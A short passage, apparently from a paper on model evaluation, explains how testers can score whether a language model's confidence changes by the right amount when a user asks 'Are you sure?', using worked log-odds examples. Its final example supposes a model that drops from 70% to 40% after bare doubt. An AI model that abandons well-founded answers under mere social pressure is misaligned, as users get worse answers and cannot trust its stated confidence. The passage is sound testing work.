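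The tester can avoid the dispute by telling the model how informative the doubt is. Suppose the model's initial confidence is 70%. If the user explains that she asks "Are you sure?" after every answer, it should stay at 70% on both views. If the prompt says that users of this service ask the question twice as often after wrong answers, it should fall to 54% on both views. The correct changes in log-odds are 0 and −0.69, so the tester can score the size of the response as well as its direction. The tester can also run the prompt without this information to measure how informative the model treats the question as being. If its confidence falls from 70% to 40% after a bare "Are you sure?", it is responding as if people ask that question 3.5 times as often when the answer is wrong.
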